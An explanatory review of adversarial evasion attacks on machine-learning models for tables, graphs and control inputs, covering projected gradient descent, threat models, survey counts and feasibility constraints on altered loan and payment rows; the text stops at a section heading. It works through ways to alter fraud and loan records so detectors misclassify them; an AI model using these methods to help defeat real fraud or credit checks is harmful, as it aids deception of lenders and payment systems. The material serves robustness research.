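# Adversarial robustness of deep learning on tables, graphs and control inputs

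## What an adversarial example is, and what the definition takes from images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, and on purpose, so that a trained model gives a wrong output for it. The usual demonstration is a photograph. A network labels a picture of a panda correctly, an attacker adjusts the pixels by amounts too small to notice, and the same network now names some other animal. Because such an attack changes only what an already trained model reads, it goes by the name of evasion attack. (Tampering with the training data is a different kind of attack, called poisoning.)

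The US standards agency, NIST (2025), dates early demonstrations of adversarial examples to 2004, when two groups of researchers fooled the linear classifiers inside spam filters. The name came later, from work on image classifiers by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reports that, for every picture they tried, they found a nearly identical one that the network misclassified. On handwritten digits, tailored changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

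A deliberate search finds failures that random testing misses, which is why people also study these attacks when they don't expect an attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

### The definition, symbol by symbol

Write f for the model, x for an input (a list of numbers) and y for its true label. An adversarial example is a second input x′ for which

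‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The difference x′ − x is the change, with one number per entry of the list. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the overall size of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single entry, so limiting it caps each pixel's change separately. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, so one pixel may change a lot if the others barely change. The L0 norm counts the entries that changed. ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. A common choice for images is 8/255 under L-infinity, which lets each pixel change by up to eight brightness steps out of 255.

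Any wrong label satisfies the condition f(x′) ≠ y, but a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. Many, but not all, researchers also require that the model classify x correctly. The definition takes y, the label of x, and applies it to x′ as well.

### A classifier small enough to attack by hand

Take a linear classifier with three inputs and the score

s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1,

which accepts when s is above zero and rejects otherwise. For x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.8) the score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, so the classifier accepts. Now let an attacker move each input by up to ε = 0.1. To push the score down, the attacker lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight, each by the full amount.

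| Input | Weight | Original value | Change | New value | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| x₂ | −1 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.5 | −0.10 |
| x₃ | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.05 |

The score falls by 0.35, to −0.15, and the classifier rejects.

No attacker can move the score further within this budget. A change δ to an input with weight w moves the score by wδ, and since δ is at most ε in size, that input contributes at most ε|w|. The largest total change is therefore ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃|) = 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. The score starts 0.2 above the threshold, so the smallest budget that can flip the decision is 0.2 / 3.5, or about 0.057. Changes chosen without regard to the weights are much less effective, since only two of the eight ways to move all three inputs up or down by 0.1 flip the decision.

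Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out what happens as inputs multiply. With n inputs and an average absolute weight m, the worst change is ε × m × n, which grows with n while the change to each single input stays as small as before. Keep the average weight above and go from three inputs to the 784 pixels of a digit image, and 0.35 becomes about 91. (A real model of that size would have smaller weights, so the figure is only an illustration.)

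### Projected gradient descent

The gradient of a deep network's loss with respect to its input plays the role, near a given input, that the weights play in a linear model. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and it is large when the output is wrong. Its gradient gives the rate at which it rises as each input entry increases. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent the standard way to use this gradient in an attack. Under an L-infinity budget, the attack runs as follows.

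1. Pick a random starting point within ε of x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Keep only the sign of each gradient entry, and move each input entry by a small step α in that direction.
4. Clip: if an entry has strayed more than ε from its original value, put it back at the edge of the allowed range.
5. Go back to step 2, perhaps a thousand times, then check whether the model's output is wrong.

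Each round computes x_new = clip(x_old + α · sign(∇L(x_old, y))), where L is the loss and ∇L its gradient. In the three-input classifier, the gradient's signs never change. Starting from x with α = 0.04, the first input goes from 0.60 to 0.56, 0.52 and then 0.48, which the clip raises to 0.50, the value in the table. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier proposed the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε. This step maximizes the loss exactly for a linear model but only approximately for a deep one, because a deep model's loss surface is curved.

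The loss can have many local maxima, so the attack could stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

### What the attacker knows, and how to score the result

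A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute.

The attacker's knowledge mainly affects the method of attack. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees at most the outputs, and must either use many queries to estimate which way to change the input, or attack a substitute model and hope that the result carries over to the target, which it often does. According to NIST, recent query-based methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Careful evaluations assume a white-box attacker because a model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands the black-box ones, while one that withstands black-box attacks may still fail against a white-box attack.

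Two easily confused scores are in use. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct inputs that the attack flips. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly and an attack flips 450 of those 900, robust accuracy is 45% and the attack success rate is 50%. The two add up to 100% only if both are computed over the same, originally correct inputs, as *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) explains. Comparing numbers across studies therefore requires checking the denominators.

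A larger problem with robust accuracy is that it depends on how good the attack was. A defence can disrupt the gradients that projected gradient descent follows, so that the attack fails even though the adversarial examples still exist. This is why researchers call for adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. One of these, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the k largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero to make the gradient useless. The inventors of nearly all thirteen defences had run their own adaptive evaluations, but these were inadequate. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has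 shown to be ineffective.

Adversarial training has survived this treatment. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers:

minimise over the parameters θ: the average over the data of [ the maximum over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, in practice projected gradient descent, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. In 2017 this produced a network with 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 75.28% under a budget of 8/255. That model scores 93.6% on unattacked pictures, where the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%. This is real progress, but the most robust model still misclassifies about a quarter of the pictures under attack, on the most studied problem in the field. The protection is also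 specific to the changes used in training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists this failure to transfer across threat models among the method's standing limitations.

### Attacking a model and verifying it

A failed attack does not show that a model is robust, because the attack may have been weak. Formal verification searches for a mathematical proof that no allowed change alters the output, or for a counterexample. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness and formal verification as giving a lower bound.

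For the three-input classifier, a successful attack at ε = 0.08 shows that the safe budget around x is smaller than 0.08, and a proof that covers every change up to 0.05 shows that it is at least 0.05. Because this classifier is linear, one line of algebra gives the exact value, 0.057. For deep networks, the exact value usually takes too much computation to find, so there is a range of budgets for which nobody has found an adversarial example or proved that none exists.

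### What pictures make easy

Dyrmishi and colleagues trace the common definition to image data, although nothing in its formula is specific to pixels. Three properties of images make the definition sensible for them.

Pixel values are continuous, or nearly so, and each can change independently of the others. Projected gradient descent relies on both properties, because it moves every entry by a small fraction and then clips each one separately. NIST counts the continuous domain as an advantage of images, since gradient methods apply to them directly. In a table, a yes-or-no field cannot change by 0.04, and a column that holds a total cannot change unless one of its parts does.

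The definition also assumes that a change with a small norm preserves a picture's meaning, which Szegedy and colleagues called "typically valid for computer vision problems". Goodfellow and colleagues gave a physical reason for it. An 8-bit image discards all differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to anything smaller. For handwritten digits they allowed a budget of 0.25, because a pixel there means ink or no ink and people can easily read images changed that much. A sensible ε therefore depends on what the numbers represent, even for images. On a loan application, even the smallest change can alter the meaning. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" affects only one field, the minimum under L0, but Dyrmishi and colleagues observe that it would probably lead to a rightful rejection. The formula would count that as a successful attack, although the model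 had made no mistake.

Finally, a person can confirm an image's true label by looking at it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), though a theoretical paper, introduces its subject with a picture of a panda and a second picture that the human eye cannot tell from the first. Looking at the two pictures takes little effort and justifies giving x′ the same label y as x. Hardly anyone could tell from forty statistics about a network connection whether it is still an intrusion. Some fields have a substitute for looking, such as running altered malware to see whether it still does harm, but someone has to build the substitute and argue that it is valid.

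### Tables, graphs and control inputs

A tabular model takes as input one row of named features, which can be numerical, such as a transaction amount, or categorical, such as employment status. In fraud detection, a typical use, an attacker might get a fraudulent payment classified as legitimate by changing the amount from 100 euros to 101. The changed row must also satisfy feasibility constraints, the rules that make a row possible in the real domain.

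A graph model takes as input a set of nodes with features and the edges that link them. It is usually a graph neural network, which updates its description of each node using those of the neighbouring nodes. Google Maps has used one to estimate travel times, with stretches of road as the nodes. An attacker can alter a node's features, much as in a table, or add and delete edges, which are either present or absent.

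A control-style model maps a few measured state variables to an action or advice for a physical system. Researchers have trained such networks to replace the large lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds as input, and advises whether to turn, which way and how sharply. These five continuous numbers fit the image definition better than a loan form does. But two encounters that differ only slightly can require different advice, and no one can tell which advice is right by looking at the numbers. The correct answer must come from a model of how the aircraft move or from a property that engineers specified beforehand.

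## How few studies there are, by the surveys' own counts

People who survey adversarial attacks outside image classification tend to remark on how little there is to survey. Dyrmishi and colleagues call the work on tables "relatively underdeveloped". Wang, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems*, found "a limited number of studies" on their subject, the plants, grids and machines that computers monitor and steer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe security research in their field as "comparatively limited". (Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error against a reward, and it is one common way to produce a control-style model.)

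Studies of tables, graphs and control inputs could be "few" in at least four senses. They could be a small share of all papers on adversarial attacks, few enough in total for one person to read them all, few relative to the number of models in use, or fairly numerous but with hardly any results that can be compared. One of these can be true without the others. A tenth of a huge literature is still a lot of papers, and an assessor would probably learn more from fifty papers that share a test set than from two hundred that don't.

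### The share that goes to images

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), which presents a method for ranking the attack risks of a given machine-learning system, gives the most direct figures on each field's share of publications. In the dataset of published attacks compiled for the method, computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications and cybersecurity for 21%, which leaves 23% for language, speech, networks, health care, finance and all other fields. The number of vision papers rose steeply from 2017 to a peak in 2021. Over that period, they outnumbered cybersecurity papers three to one and language papers ten to one.

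To build the dataset, Shapira and colleagues searched Google Scholar with a long list of queries, most of which paired a type of attack with a field, such as "Black-Box Evasion attack Finance". They kept papers published from 2010 onward in a fixed list of conferences and journals. They then used a language model, ChatGPT-4o, to find the attacks in these papers and write a separate record for each one. The researchers checked 50 random records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8.

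A score of 0.8 would be a concern for anyone using the success rates in those records. It matters less for the split by field, because a program that misreads a table of results can usually still identify a paper as being about photographs. The gap between 56% and 21% is also wide enough that it would likely remain even with many errors.

The categories are a bigger problem, because they sort papers by field of application rather than by type of input. A fraud detector reads a table, but a paper on it would go under finance or cybersecurity. A paper on a graph model could go under almost any category. None of the queries mentions tables, graphs or control, and the dataset covers every kind of attack, including poisoning and model theft. Cybersecurity's 21% therefore can't be used as the share of papers on tables. The figures give only an upper limit. Everything outside vision, including language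 and speech, makes up 44% of the dataset, so tables, graphs and control together make up less than that.

The list of venues also affects the result. It has no venue for control engineering or power systems, and it includes only 16 of the 46 venues in which Dyrmishi and colleagues found attacks on tabular models. It does not plainly favour images, since it has eleven security conferences and only five for vision, though those five are very large.

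### Fifty-three papers on tables

For tables, Dyrmishi and colleagues counted the studies. In late February and early March 2025, they searched four academic databases for "tabular data" in combination with "adversarial attack" or "adversarial example", and had 853 papers after removing duplicates. They screened titles and abstracts, which left 40. Four were behind paywalls, and 22 of the other 36 met the criteria. They then followed citations to and from those 22, went through the top 100 results on Google Scholar, and found another 31, for a total of 53.

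The total is 53 papers, which first appeared between 2018 and 2024, an average of between seven and eight a year worldwide.

The number is small partly because the reviewers counted only papers that introduced a new attack. They left out papers mainly about defences, papers that tested models with existing attacks, and papers on attacks that change the raw object, such as a malware file, rather than the row of features extracted from it. A count of all papers on the robustness of tabular models would be larger.

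The 53 papers describe 61 attacks, 58 of which target classifiers. Hardly any target models that predict a quantity, such as a price or a credit limit. Of the papers, 24 present their method as suitable for tables in general, 19 deal with security (network intrusion, phishing, spam), and five deal with finance. The remaining five cover other subjects, including cyber-physical systems, ad clicks and access control. Someone assessing a lending model can therefore draw on the five finance papers, some of which concern card fraud, and on general papers that may or may not have used lending data.

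The number of papers on tables grew until 2021 and then levelled off. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that researchers may have turned to foundation models and generative AI. Vision papers peaked in the same year in Shapira and colleagues' dataset, so the levelling-off is probably not specific to tables.

### Control counts that include image papers

Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, screened 950 papers from January 2011 to November 2018 and kept 83. Only 27 came from the database search, and the other 56 came from following references. The largest group, 31 papers, is about making networks easier to interpret. Another 17 are about robustness, mostly to adversarial examples. Proving or monitoring safety properties accounts for 13, hardware and software faults for 11, and test coverage for 7. The other four present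 no detailed method.

Seventeen papers in eight years is few, and even that count overstates the work on control. The 17 include Goodfellow and colleagues' paper on the fast gradient sign method, and the 31 on interpretability include *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Both report experiments on images. Including them is defensible, because the network in a self-driving car may well be an image classifier, but it means that fewer than 17 of the papers study networks that read a few sensor values. Zhang and Li mention restriction to tasks such as image classification as a limit of existing robustness methods, but don't say how many papers it affects.

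They also sort the 83 papers by application, assigning 59 to safety-critical systems in general, 13 to cars, five to aircraft, five to robots and one to health care. "Smart grid" was one of their search terms, but their results have no separate category for power grids.

These counts are now out of date. Of the 83 papers in the review, 68 date from 2016 or later, so it covers only the beginning of a rise in publications.

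Wang and colleagues cover a later period, mainly from 2018 to March 2023. They combined "adversarial machine learning" with terms such as "smart grid", "sensor network" and "healthcare" on Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, and looked at the first five pages of results for each combination. For attacks, they left out all white-box work, on the ground that an outsider very rarely has complete knowledge of a model inside a real plant. (For defences they included it.)

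Excluding white-box attacks is reasonable for describing likely attackers, but it is a serious drawback for judging how thoroughly anyone has tested these models, because a white-box attack is the harder test. White-box attacks make up 23 of the 61 attacks on tables and 52% of the records in Shapira and colleagues' dataset. If the share for cyber-physical systems is similar to either, the exclusion removed roughly 40 to 50% of the attacks.

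The survey also covers more than control. It includes network intrusion detectors, which raise alarms about a plant but do not control it. Wang and colleagues included even detectors that monitor ordinary internet traffic, because they found few studies and datasets for industrial protocols.

### Graphs and reinforcement learning

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) reviewed attacks on what they called the "three popular data types", which did not include tables. They gave graphs their own section, six years before Dyrmishi and colleagues published what they believe to be the first systematic review of attacks on tables. Xu and colleagues could already cite, among other results, a 2018 demonstration by Zügner and colleagues that changing a couple of edges can mislead a graph neural network.

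The review by Xu and colleagues has a section on graphs, so attacks on graph models were an established topic by 2019, and graphs are very likely better covered than tables today. But we can't tell how much better from a section in a review, because it is not a count of papers. The review also treats images as the standard case, explaining the main attacks and defences on image classifiers before turning to graphs and text.

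Shapira and colleagues' dataset cannot supply the missing counts because it doesn't separate graph models from tabular ones. A graph neural network and a tabular model that both detect fraud would count as finance or cybersecurity.

On reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues summarise what they call "representative literature" from 2021 to 2025, so their selection cannot show how large the field is. They observe that earlier reviews dealt mostly with classifiers trained on labelled examples, which fits the general picture of neglect but is not a count of studies.

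Even a full count of studies would need sorting before it showed much about control. Wu and colleagues classify attacks on an agent's observations, its actions, its rewards and the model itself, but only changing a trained agent's observations counts as evasion in the sense used here. The agents also differ, and the successes in the survey include systems that play Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and driving systems that process camera and laser data. Attacking a driving agent through its camera is more like altering the panda picture than like attacking a collision-avoidance network that reads five numbers.

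### What a search for "tabular data" misses

Dyrmishi and colleagues' own figures show how poorly the phrase "tabular data" picks out work on tables. The database search produced hundreds of papers that the reviewers had to discard, and it still found only 22 of the 53 they kept. (Some of the other 31 turned up on Google Scholar under the same search terms, so not all of them lack the phrase. The review does not split the 31 by route.)

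The reason is that researchers usually name their problem after the application. The earliest of the 53 papers, and by far the most cited (426 citations), is Lin and colleagues' 2018 attack on network intrusion detectors. The detectors read tabular inputs, but Lin and colleagues did not present their work as an attack on tabular data. The first paper to treat tables as a subject in their own right, by Ballet and colleagues in 2019, has 115 citations. Other papers among the 53 describe attacks on a denial-of-service detector, an ad-click predictor and a spam-account filter, and none of these papers has "tabular" in its title. A search for the phrase finds such a paper only if the words occur elsewhere in the record.

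It is hard to say how many papers the search missed, but there are signs that it was more than a handful. Wang and colleagues compare eight earlier surveys that touch on their subject, three of which deal only with network-level attacks. A topic with several surveys of its own must have a fair number of papers, yet only 19 of the 53 papers on tables deal with security of any kind. The strict criteria account for part of the difference, and the search phrase probably accounts for some of the rest.

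Each survey has its own version of this problem, as a comparison of what they looked for makes plain.

| Survey | Search terms | Papers from | Left out on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | Mostly a kind of attack plus one of seven fields, such as "Finance" | 2010 onward | Venues outside a fixed list |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | "Adversarial attack" or "adversarial example", plus "tabular data" | 2018 to 2024 (as found) | Defences, tests with existing attacks, attacks on raw objects |
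| Zhang and Li | A system such as "smart grid", plus "safety", a term for testing and a term such as "deep learning" | 2011 to 2018 | Papers with no approach to testing or verification |
| Wang and colleagues | "Adversarial machine learning" plus a setting such as "industrial control system" | Mainly 2018 to March 2023 | White-box attacks, wireless signals |

A hypothetical paper on fooling a neural network that calculates power flow in an electricity grid might have "power system" in its title, appear in a power-engineering journal, and mention neither safety nor tabular data. The journal is not on Shapira and colleagues' list, and the paper would lack both the phrase that Dyrmishi and colleagues required and the word "safety" that Zhang and Li required. Only Wang and colleagues would have had a fair chance of finding it, and they would have discarded it if the attack was white-box.

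Other work fits under several headings. Wang and colleagues describe a tank of sulphuric acid with a detector that has learned how two sensors' readings move together. An attacker who adds 12 cm to the first sensor's reading, enough to reach the overflow level, sets off an alarm, but can stop it by adjusting the second sensor's reading until the pair looks normal. The detector takes a row of numbers as input, like any tabular model, but it monitors a physical process for security, so a paper about it could count towards tables, control or cybersecurity. The 53 papers on tables include attacks on intrusion detectors for industrial control systems, which is Wang and colleagues' subject. Adding the surveys' totals would count some papers twice and still miss others.

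Evidence on a particular model is therefore easier to find by searching for its application ("credit scoring", "intrusion detection", "load forecasting") as well as its type of input. The published counts are best read as minimums.

### Papers for each model in use

None of these surveys counts the models in use, so there is no way to calculate the number of studies per model. The only evidence is the mismatch between how models or data are used and how few papers the surveys found. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe tabular data as widely used in health care, finance and cybersecurity, but found only five papers on finance. Zhang and Li found one paper on health care, although they mention an AI-powered device for continuous insulin delivery that US regulators had already approved.

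Shapira and colleagues incidentally provide another hint. They tested their method on six systems that organisations actually run, which score product reviews, classify malware in email, steer traffic in a mobile network, rank product photographs, direct satellite beams and judge the relevance of products. Only one, the ranking of photographs, is clearly a vision system, while vision makes up 56% of the publications in their dataset. The six were picked for their diversity, so they are not a representative sample, and a proper survey of working models might give a different result. Still, it seems unlikely that the models in use are as concentrated on images as the research is.

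This is probably the sense in which the shortage matters most to an assessor, and it is the one with the worst data.

### Results that nobody can compare

Research on image classifiers has common benchmarks. When two defences are tested on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, at least the images and the limit are the same, which makes Bunzel's ranking possible. For tables, Dyrmishi and colleagues counted 61 datasets across the 53 papers, and 32 of the datasets appear in only one study (34 in the review's summary). Only five appear in more than four studies. Twelve papers use only one dataset and another 22 use two.

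Studies that share a dataset may still run different tests, because researchers often prepare the data in their own way and end up with different columns. Some datasets also cover subjects where nobody would conceivably gain from causing a misclassification, such as a set of iris flower measurements from 1936.

The measures of success vary too. Most papers report an attack success rate or robust accuracy, but six use the evasion increase rate, which divides accuracy on attacked inputs by accuracy on the originals. A model that falls from 90% to 45% accuracy and one that falls from 60% to 30% both get 0.5, so readers can't tell from the ratio alone how accurate a model was before the attack.

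Rerunning the attacks under common conditions would solve much of this, but only 21 of the 61 have public code. One passage of the review gives 21 as the number without code, but its tables support 21 as the number with code. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that many papers on attacks based on generative networks neither cite one another nor compare their attacks.

There is even less evidence on defences. Nineteen of the 53 papers test their attack against a defended model, and 15 of those try only one defence. Eighteen of the 19 test adversarial training or a variant of it, so there is almost no evidence on how other defences perform.

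All 53 papers report how well their attack works, and Dyrmishi and colleagues suspect that journals and conferences accept a new attack only if it succeeds. If they are right, findings that a tabular model withstood a new attack would seldom be published, and an average of the published success rates would overstate how easily such models fail.

Finally, the papers differ in what they allow the attacker to do. Forty-four impose a feasibility constraint. Of these, 33 keep certain columns fixed, such as date of birth, 38 require each value to have the right type or range, and 28 require relations between columns to hold, such as a total equalling the sum of its parts. Only 13 impose all three. An attack has more ways to succeed if it may violate these constraints, so two papers can report very different success rates on the same model and data even if neither attack is better.

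## When a changed table row is possible and realistic

Suppose a lender's model receives a loan application as one row: income 40,000, debt 12,000 and debt-to-income ratio 0.30. The model rejects it, but would accept the same row with a ratio of 0.25. Projected gradient descent would find this change easily, since it only has to lower one number by 0.05. But 12,000 divided by 40,000 is 0.30, so the changed row is impossible, and the lender's software could reject it before running the model by dividing debt by income. To reach 0.25 with a possible row, the attacker has to change the debt or income as well, for example by lowering the debt to 10,000 or raising the income to 48,000.

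### Three kinds of feasibility constraint

Dyrmishi and colleagues use the terms "mutability constraints" and "structural constraints" for two kinds of rules. Mutability constraints keep certain columns fixed, such as the date of birth in the loan application. Structural constraints set valid types and ranges, so employment status must be one of the options on the form. The third kind covers relations between columns, such as the ratio's dependence on debt and income.

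Structural constraints on categories take some work to satisfy. A model usually receives a category as a group of 0-or-1 columns, exactly one of which is 1 (one-hot encoding). An attack that moves every column by a small fraction breaks this rule. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment card that becomes partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

Relations can be more elaborate than a ratio. Zeng and colleagues also use data from the lending platform Lending Club, where the monthly instalment follows from the amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

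instalment = L · r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1).

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14. An attacker who cuts the amount to 9,000 must also cut the instalment to 298.93.

Of the 28 papers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' review that enforce relations between columns, 19 use explicit rules. Researchers wrote these rules by hand in 14 papers and extracted them automatically in the other five. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes CaFA, an attack that mines the data for combinations of values that never occur and treats them as forbidden. Mined rules can be wrong, because a possible combination may be missing from the data by chance. For example, if no applicant under 25 in the data earns more than 60,000, the rule excludes such applicants even though they could exist. Mining can also miss a real rule, which lets impossible rows through.

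Thirteen papers rely at least partly on a method that keeps the columns consistent only implicitly, usually a generative model trained to produce rows like the real ones. This is risky because generated rows can still break the rules, as up to 99% did in a study cited by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

### Filtering afterwards, or obeying the rules throughout

An evaluator can run an ordinary attack and discard the impossible rows, or keep the attack within the rules at every step. Zeng and colleagues compared these methods on the same neural network with the same perturbation budget. On the Lending Club data, filtering alone would have made the model look almost immune, because it left an average of only 3.7 possible rows, from a test set of roughly 27,000, on which the attack had changed the model's decision. Recalculating the instalment after every step raised the number to 2,071, and also freezing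 the columns that a borrower cannot edit, such as credit-bureau records, raised it to 2,832.3.

The attack did better with fewer columns to change, probably only because freezing columns stopped it from breaking other rules (for example, that an applicant's open accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts). In the second run, 73.2% of the changed decisions were on possible rows, which implies about 2,830 changed decisions in all. That is nearly the same as in the third run, so freezing columns probably didn't help the attack fool the model.

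On IEEE-CIS, a set of online card payments, freezing columns had the opposite effect. Repairing the categories at each step raised the count from 0 to 93.7, and freezing columns then cut it to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's reliance on columns that the payer cannot edit. A test therefore needs to specify separately which rows are possible and which columns an attacker controls.

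### Plausibility and the true label

A possible row can still look suspicious. A row is plausible if it looks realistic to someone who knows the field. Semantic preservation is a separate requirement that the correct answer stay the same when the row is changed. The examples below apply these criteria to changes in the loan application.

| Change | Possible? | Plausible? | Same correct decision? |
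|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to 0.25, nothing else | No | No | No such applicant exists |
| Debt to 10,000, ratio to 0.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes if the applicant hid 2,000 of debt, perhaps not if they repaid it |
| "Employed" to "unemployed" | Yes | Doubtful with an income of 40,000 | Perhaps not |
| Income to 400,000, ratio to 0.03 | Yes | Doubtful if the applicant wants a small loan | Yes if the figure is false |

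The reduced debt is a harder case than the lost job, because the row is the same whether the applicant lied about the debt or repaid some of it. Repayment probably lowers the risk of default, but a lie doesn't change it. The correct decision therefore depends on why the debt figure changed, which can't be determined from the row.

Researchers have paid far more attention to feasibility than to plausibility or preserved meaning. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' review, 44 papers deal with feasibility, 11 with plausibility and six with preserved meaning. The last two counts are generous. Two of the 11 papers on plausibility only round integer features and keep values in range, which are structural constraints. Of the six on preserved meaning, three avoid changing features closely tied to the behaviour of a class, one preserves correlations with the outcome, one keeps values within the range seen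 for the class, and one argues that a small change is enough.

Of the 53 papers, 34 use a norm as an attack objective. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that this is because norms fit the attacks borrowed from image research and no standard alternative exists. But norms work badly when a table mixes column types. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni et al., 2024) points out that L2 and L-infinity are meaningful only if all columns are numerical and share a scale. In raw units, a change of 2,000 in income outweighs any change in a column of ratios. Rescaling the columns helps, but then the result depends on the scaling chosen.

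Categories remain a problem even after rescaling. Switching a one-hot category changes two columns by 1 each, so an L-infinity budget of 0.1 rules it out. Zeng and colleagues use this budget, so their counts leave out applicants who get a loan by giving a different purpose for it.

### Weighting changes by what an expert would check

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, kept the norm but weighted it. In their example, an applicant gives false information to get a loan, and an expert mainly checks the fields that matter most, such as income. The applicant is better off changing a field the expert will skim over, such as the number of pets.

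Ballet and colleagues give each column a weight for how likely an expert is to check it. They multiply the change in each column by its weight and take the norm of the result. If income has a weight of 0.9 and pets a weight of 0.1, both on rescaled columns, moving income by 0.1 counts as 0.09 and moving pets by 0.5 counts as 0.05. The change to pets is larger but less noticeable by this measure.

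The LowProFool attack searches for a row that gets the wanted decision with a small weighted change. On four credit datasets, it succeeded for 86% to 97% of rows. DeepFool, an image attack, seeks the smallest change. LowProFool's changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's in unweighted L2 distance, but smaller by the weighted measure on all four datasets.

The second result is less impressive because LowProFool minimises the weighted measure and DeepFool does not. Ballet and colleagues also had no expert look at the rows, and used each column's correlation with the outcome to set the weights as a stand-in for an expert's judgement. On the Australian credit data, the average weighted change was about four times the distance from an application to its nearest neighbour, so the altered applications were not very close to the originals.

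The method also only partly addresses feasibility. Ballet and colleagues dropped categories without a natural order, so the attack could not change a field like marital status. They clipped each column to the range found in the data, but this would not stop an attack from lowering only the debt ratio.

The weights do help keep the true label unchanged, though. If a column barely correlates with repayment, changing it is unlikely to change whether the applicant deserves the loan.

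### Replacing distance by cost and gain

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replace distance with expense as the main limit on an attacker's changes. Their example is a fraudster who edits a payment to get it past a detector. They argue that it is unclear whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, counts as imperceptible. They add that this may not matter, since a fraudster would happily make a very perceptible change, from $200 to $2,000, if the detector let it through.

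They replace the condition ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε with

c(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where c is the cost of turning x into x′ and ε can now be a sum of money. A cost can apply to any type of column, and raising a value can cost more than lowering it. In a second version, the attacker also considers the gain g from a successful attack. The utility is

u = g − c,

and the attacker goes ahead only if u is at least τ, the smallest acceptable profit.

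Suppose a fraudster must buy a different type of card for $20 and a new email address for $1 to evade the detector. The attack makes $179 if the payment is worth $200 to the fraudster, but loses $6 if it is worth $15. Even if both attacks change the row in the same way, only the profitable one is worth defending against.

A defender will rarely know the attacker's costs. Kireev and colleagues argue that a lower bound is enough, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. A more serious limitation is that they avoided columns that depend on one another in their experiments and treated the changeable ones as independent. A column such as the debt ratio, which depends on other columns, would need extra rules.

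They also drop the requirement that the changed row keep its true label. They consider a row a valid threat if it is possible, stays within the attacker's budget and achieves the attacker's goal, and they call also requiring the same label "counterproductive".

This is convincing for card fraud and has little downside there, because a payment with a stolen card is fraudulent on any phone. But a credit applicant who repays 2,000 of debt to get under a threshold has become a somewhat better risk, and the lender may be right to approve the loan. Kireev and colleagues also tested their method on home-loan applications, where they let the attacker change 28 of 33 columns. Their definition would treat an applicant who improved their finances the same as one who lied about them. This may suit a lender who wants to know how much money applicants could extract, but the resulting success rate doesn't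 directly measure how often the model is wrong, since some of the changed decisions may be correct.

### Changing the row and changing the real object

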